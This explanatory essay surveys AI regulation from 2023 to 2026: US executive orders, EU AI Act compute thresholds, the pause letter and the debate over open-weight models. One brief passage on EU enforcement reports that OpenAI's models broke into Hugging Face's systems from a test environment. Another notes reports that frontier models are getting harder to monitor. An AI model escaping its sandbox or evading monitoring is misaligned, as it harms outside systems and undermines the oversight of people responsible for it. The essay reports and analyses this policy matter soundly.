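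The IEEE Spectrum extract contains no comparable discussion of technical feasibility or enforcement.

### What agencies completed

Tiedrich was "personally optimistic" that the order would move things in the right direction. That is hard to test, but the agencies did better than Ho's figures for earlier orders suggested they would. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation met its 90-day deadline to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. OMB issued its guidance on government AI on 28 March 2024, the day it was due, and later added a memorandum on buying AI. In July the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due by then.

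The administration was assessing its own work in that announcement, and many of the tasks required only a plan, a report or a draft. The Commerce Department had proposed two rules that would bind companies, one for cloud providers and one requiring regular reports from AI developers, but neither was final when Biden left office.

Kaushik argued that the order stood a better chance than most because it had support "from the very top", an argument that held only while Biden was president.

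### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked actions and gives no reason specific to AI.

Biden's order was replaced on 23 January by the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), and some accounts, including Glover's, mistakenly give that date for the revocation. The confusion is understandable, since the replacement's introduction says it "revokes certain existing AI policies", but a later section refers to Biden's order as already revoked. Trump confirmed the earlier date in a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

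In the replacement order, Trump told his advisers to review all actions taken under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Days later, the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) noted that the effects were still hard to predict.

OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda and replaced both in April 2025. The new versions kept the chief AI officers whom Biden had required agencies to appoint, as well as minimum practices for government AI with a high impact on people. NIST's finished guide to generative AI remained available, and the research resource pilot continued. The compulsory reports and the White House AI Council lost their basis when Biden's order was revoked.

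The government continued to test powerful models by agreement with AI companies. When Trump signed a new order on AI in June 2026, most major AI companies already let the government test their models for safety risks before release, according to an Atlantic article quoted in The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?*. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that the new order asks companies for early access to their most capable models for a cybersecurity review. Unlike the reporting duty in Biden's order, this request is formally voluntary.

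## Where the coverage placed the safety of frontier models

European and American officials both used the amount of computation in training to decide which AI models needed special oversight. The final AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). Laursen could not have reported this threshold in 2021, because the Commission's draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure.

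### What the thresholds trigger

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk also have to address dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They must test their models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act excuses open-source developers from some of the documentation unless their model poses systemic risk.

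Exceeding the EU threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

In the United States, companies training models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights (the trained parameters) and their red-teaming results. A much lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

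A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text that the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

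Meta released the open-weight models Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The first has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The second has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

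| Model | Estimated operations | Above the EU threshold (10²⁵)? | Above the US threshold (10²⁶)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

A model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens would cross the EU's threshold for training computation at about 107 billion parameters and the US one at about 1.07 trillion. Regulators like this measure because developers know it early and can calculate it without testing the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer with better data or methods can build a more capable model with the same computation.

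### What the explainers told readers

A reporter writing on the day of Biden's order would probably have relied on the fact sheet the White House published with it. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) reprints the passage on powerful models. The passage says companies must notify the government when training "any foundation model that poses a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health, and must share their red-teaming results.

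The fact sheet mentions the reporting requirements but omits the compute thresholds that trigger them, so readers could not tell which companies had to report. Zvi's criticism that it left out these requirements, which he called "the biggest game in the whole document", is therefore slightly unfair.

The extract from IEEE Spectrum's October 2023 explainer does not mention the thresholds or the reports. Both may appear later in the article, but readers who stopped after its opening paragraphs would not have learned that the order required anything of the developers of the largest models.

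The number would have helped even engineers who would never train such a model. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the US threshold. An engineer at a company training one could have ruled out the reporting duty in a minute. With only the fact sheet's phrase "serious risk" to go by, the company might have consulted a lawyer.

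### The letter calling for a pause

Spectrum had covered worries about frontier models six months before the order. Margo Anderson's April 2023 article, *"AI Pause" Open Letter Stokes Fear and Controversy*, reported on the Future of Life Institute's open letter and on why some IEEE members had signed it.

Their reasons varied. Duncan Steel, a professor at the University of Michigan, worried that programmers could turn AI against a society's moral and political standards, and wanted an unbiased group to write standards for everyone who supplies or uses it. Stephen Deiss, a retired engineer, objected that companies were distributing the technology freely without any review or regulation to prevent harm. Nell Watson, an AI ethicist who has taught IEEE courses, was concerned about cloned voices and automated conversations.

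Some signatories had doubts about the letter. Watson questioned whether a moratorium would work, since less scrupulous developers were unlikely to observe it. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, would have written the letter differently but thought it would help to let things settle before companies built the next models. He worried most that people would think the letter asked for more than it did.

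Anderson's article gave some grounds for that concern. She described the letter as calling for a "cessation of research" on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. But as Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported, the letter asked laboratories to pause only the training of such systems, for at least six months. Researchers could have kept studying existing models under its terms, including how to make them safer.

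The letter also didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4", which could have meant more parameters, more computation or better test scores. The later rules at least specified a measure by setting thresholds for computation.

Anderson also reported an objection from Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, that distant scenarios distract from the harm AI is already doing. The objection fits the letter's question of whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them. It applies less well to the IEEE members, who mostly worried about the misuse of systems that already existed. The article is a useful record of what these members thought, but they were few and had chosen to sign, so their views cannot show what IEEE's membership as a whole believed.

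### Harris's case against open-weight models

*Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous*, a guest article IEEE Spectrum published in January 2024, contains the most detailed argument about frontier safety in the four articles. Harris argued that a developer loses control of a model once anyone can download its weights, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, close accounts and fix weaknesses as people find them. His main example was Llama 2, which Meta released with a 27-page guide to responsible use. Other people made an "uncensored" version without the safety features and offered it as a free download on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Meta could do little about it.

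In the longer version of the argument, written for Tech Policy Press, Harris emphasized that a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model's weights cannot recall the copies. He expected the greatest danger to come from organized groups with technical skill but without the means to train a comparable model. He also pointed out that researchers had used open models to find attacks that worked on closed ones.

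Harris described himself as a long-time participant in the open-source movement and did not think every open model was a threat. He thought developers should be free to release their models if they could show that the models could not be repurposed for harm.

Harris's proposals in Spectrum included a pause on new open releases, registration and licensing, legal liability for misuse, and openness about training data, according to a summary of *Open Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous* on the aggregator Best of AI. In the longer essay, he also called for independent audits, mandatory incident reporting, and checks on who buys powerful hardware. Social media platforms would have to label content to show where it came from. A new or existing regulator would be able to block a model's release, a power he noted was missing from Biden's order.

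Two details would have made Harris's proposals much stricter than they look. The first is his definition of a higher-risk model. He suggested several possible tests, and meeting any one of them would have been enough to make a model higher-risk. They included the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a training cost above $100,000 and a size above 10 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table is below both legal thresholds but is seven times his size limit. The compute test would hardly matter, because a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would cost far more than $100,000 to train.

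To end the pause, developers would have to ensure that removing the safety features was not much cheaper or easier than training a similar model from scratch. No developer had a reliable way to do that, so the pause could have become an indefinite ban on new open models.

Harris concluded that nearly all of his rules made sense for closed models too, and that closed developers would find them easier to follow. He is right, which means that rules worded the same for everyone could still stop almost all open releases.

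### The replies to Harris

R Street, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, repeated the phrase "uniquely dangerous" in its reply, *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*. It argued that restrictions would reduce innovation, competition and transparency, and that "there is nothing dangerous about transparency". This answers only part of Harris's case. Inspecting a model does help researchers find flaws, but Harris objected that people could also modify the model and that its maker could not take it back.

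R Street's better evidence was a report that Biden's order had commissioned from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The report, published on 30 July 2024, found too little evidence on "marginal risks" to justify restricting model weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in the future. Marginal risk is the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. A chatbot that repeats instructions from a public textbook, for example, adds little danger.

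The NTIA did agree with some of what Harris said about the technology. In its report's *Public Safety* chapter, the agency accepted that several common safeguards do not work reliably once a model's weights are public. It also wrote that experiments with open models can reveal ways to attack closed ones, although the same experiments help researchers develop defences. Weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release might help, but the agency thought the relative effectiveness of such methods was poorly understood.

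The main disagreement was therefore over the burden of proof. Harris wanted developers to show that a model was safe before release, while the NTIA wanted evidence of added danger before the government restricted anything. For the models of early 2024, the NTIA had the better case, because Harris's limits would have covered many models with no demonstrated ability to cause serious new harm. His point about irreversibility becomes stronger as models improve, since evidence found after a release comes too late to stop that release.

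### The dispute over open models in 2026

Evidence of misuse has since grown. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes research by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, which found criminals exploiting thousands of open models, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, for scams, phishing and other crimes. The finding supports Harris's prediction that people would remove safety features and abuse the results. It doesn't measure marginal risk, because criminals might have done much of the same with other tools.

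Open models have also come closer to the frontier. R Street's *Model Panic* reports that GLM 5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu, performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open model about six months behind the best closed one and says this gap has held for several years. Both claims can be true because models with similar test scores can differ in abilities the test does not measure.

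Astral Codex Ten opposes an immediate ban on open weights, although its author doubts that they can continue indefinitely. It argues partly that closed models would give people six months' warning of what open ones will be able to do. That warning helps only if governments and companies act on it, and a defence against a new kind of cyberattack can take longer than six months to reach every hospital and local utility.

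In Washington, the argument has partly moved from misuse to competition with China. On 22 July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that the Chinese company Moonshot had built its K3 model by "distilling" Anthropic's Fable at industrial scale. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) explains that distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that open source was "not open season on American IP". Distillation is also a problem for compute thresholds, because a developer can copy some of a large model's ability into a smaller one trained with far less computation.

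The Trump administration exempted American open models from its new review of powerful AI. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal that only makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would submit them for testing. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

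Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense* suggests that officials expect developers to fix an open model's flaws as it spreads. If so, their reasoning has the weakness Harris identified, because nobody can make the owner of a downloaded copy install the fix. Harris wanted open models to face the same rules as closed ones, but they face fewer in this framework.

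The EU has gone further in his direction. Developers of open models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, such as the 405-billion-parameter model in the table, have the same systemic-risk duties as developers of closed ones.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. These duties were missing from the draft Laursen described, but the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect them, so the EU began enforcing them well before most of the duties he explained.

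*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists four main powers that the Commission's AI Office gained on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order companies to take corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

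An incident the previous month had already shown how much regulators depended on companies for information. OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In September the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes recall as the strongest measure in the Act and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents.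 Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because the EU had just postponed the high-risk duties.

A recall would work best against a model that runs on its developer's own computers. The Commission could do little against an open model beyond stopping further distribution in the EU.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter.

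Civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders that month to go beyond asking questions and to use evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. In an open letter, they pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. Those checks would require staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

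### The June 2026 order on early access

The US government no longer uses a published compute threshold. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order bases federal review on a model's ability in cyberattack and defence. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring that ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

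Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered and give officials access to it for up to 30 days. The order sets this period before the model's release to "other trusted partners", a selected group that may receive it before the public does, though news reports often describe it as access before the model's release. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

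Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework "voluntary" in name only. The liberal think tank calls the controls on Anthropic a stark contradiction of the June order. That goes too far legally, because the order disclaims licensing only under its own section on frontier models, and the Commerce Department relied on a separate power. The argument is more convincing as a description of the pressure on companies. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be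 risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

The administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gizmodo attributes the secrecy to the order, but the order requires only the measurement process to be classified. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's critique, reported in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. A developer can estimate with one multiplication whether a planned model will cross the EU threshold, but has to ask the US government whether its framework covers the same model.
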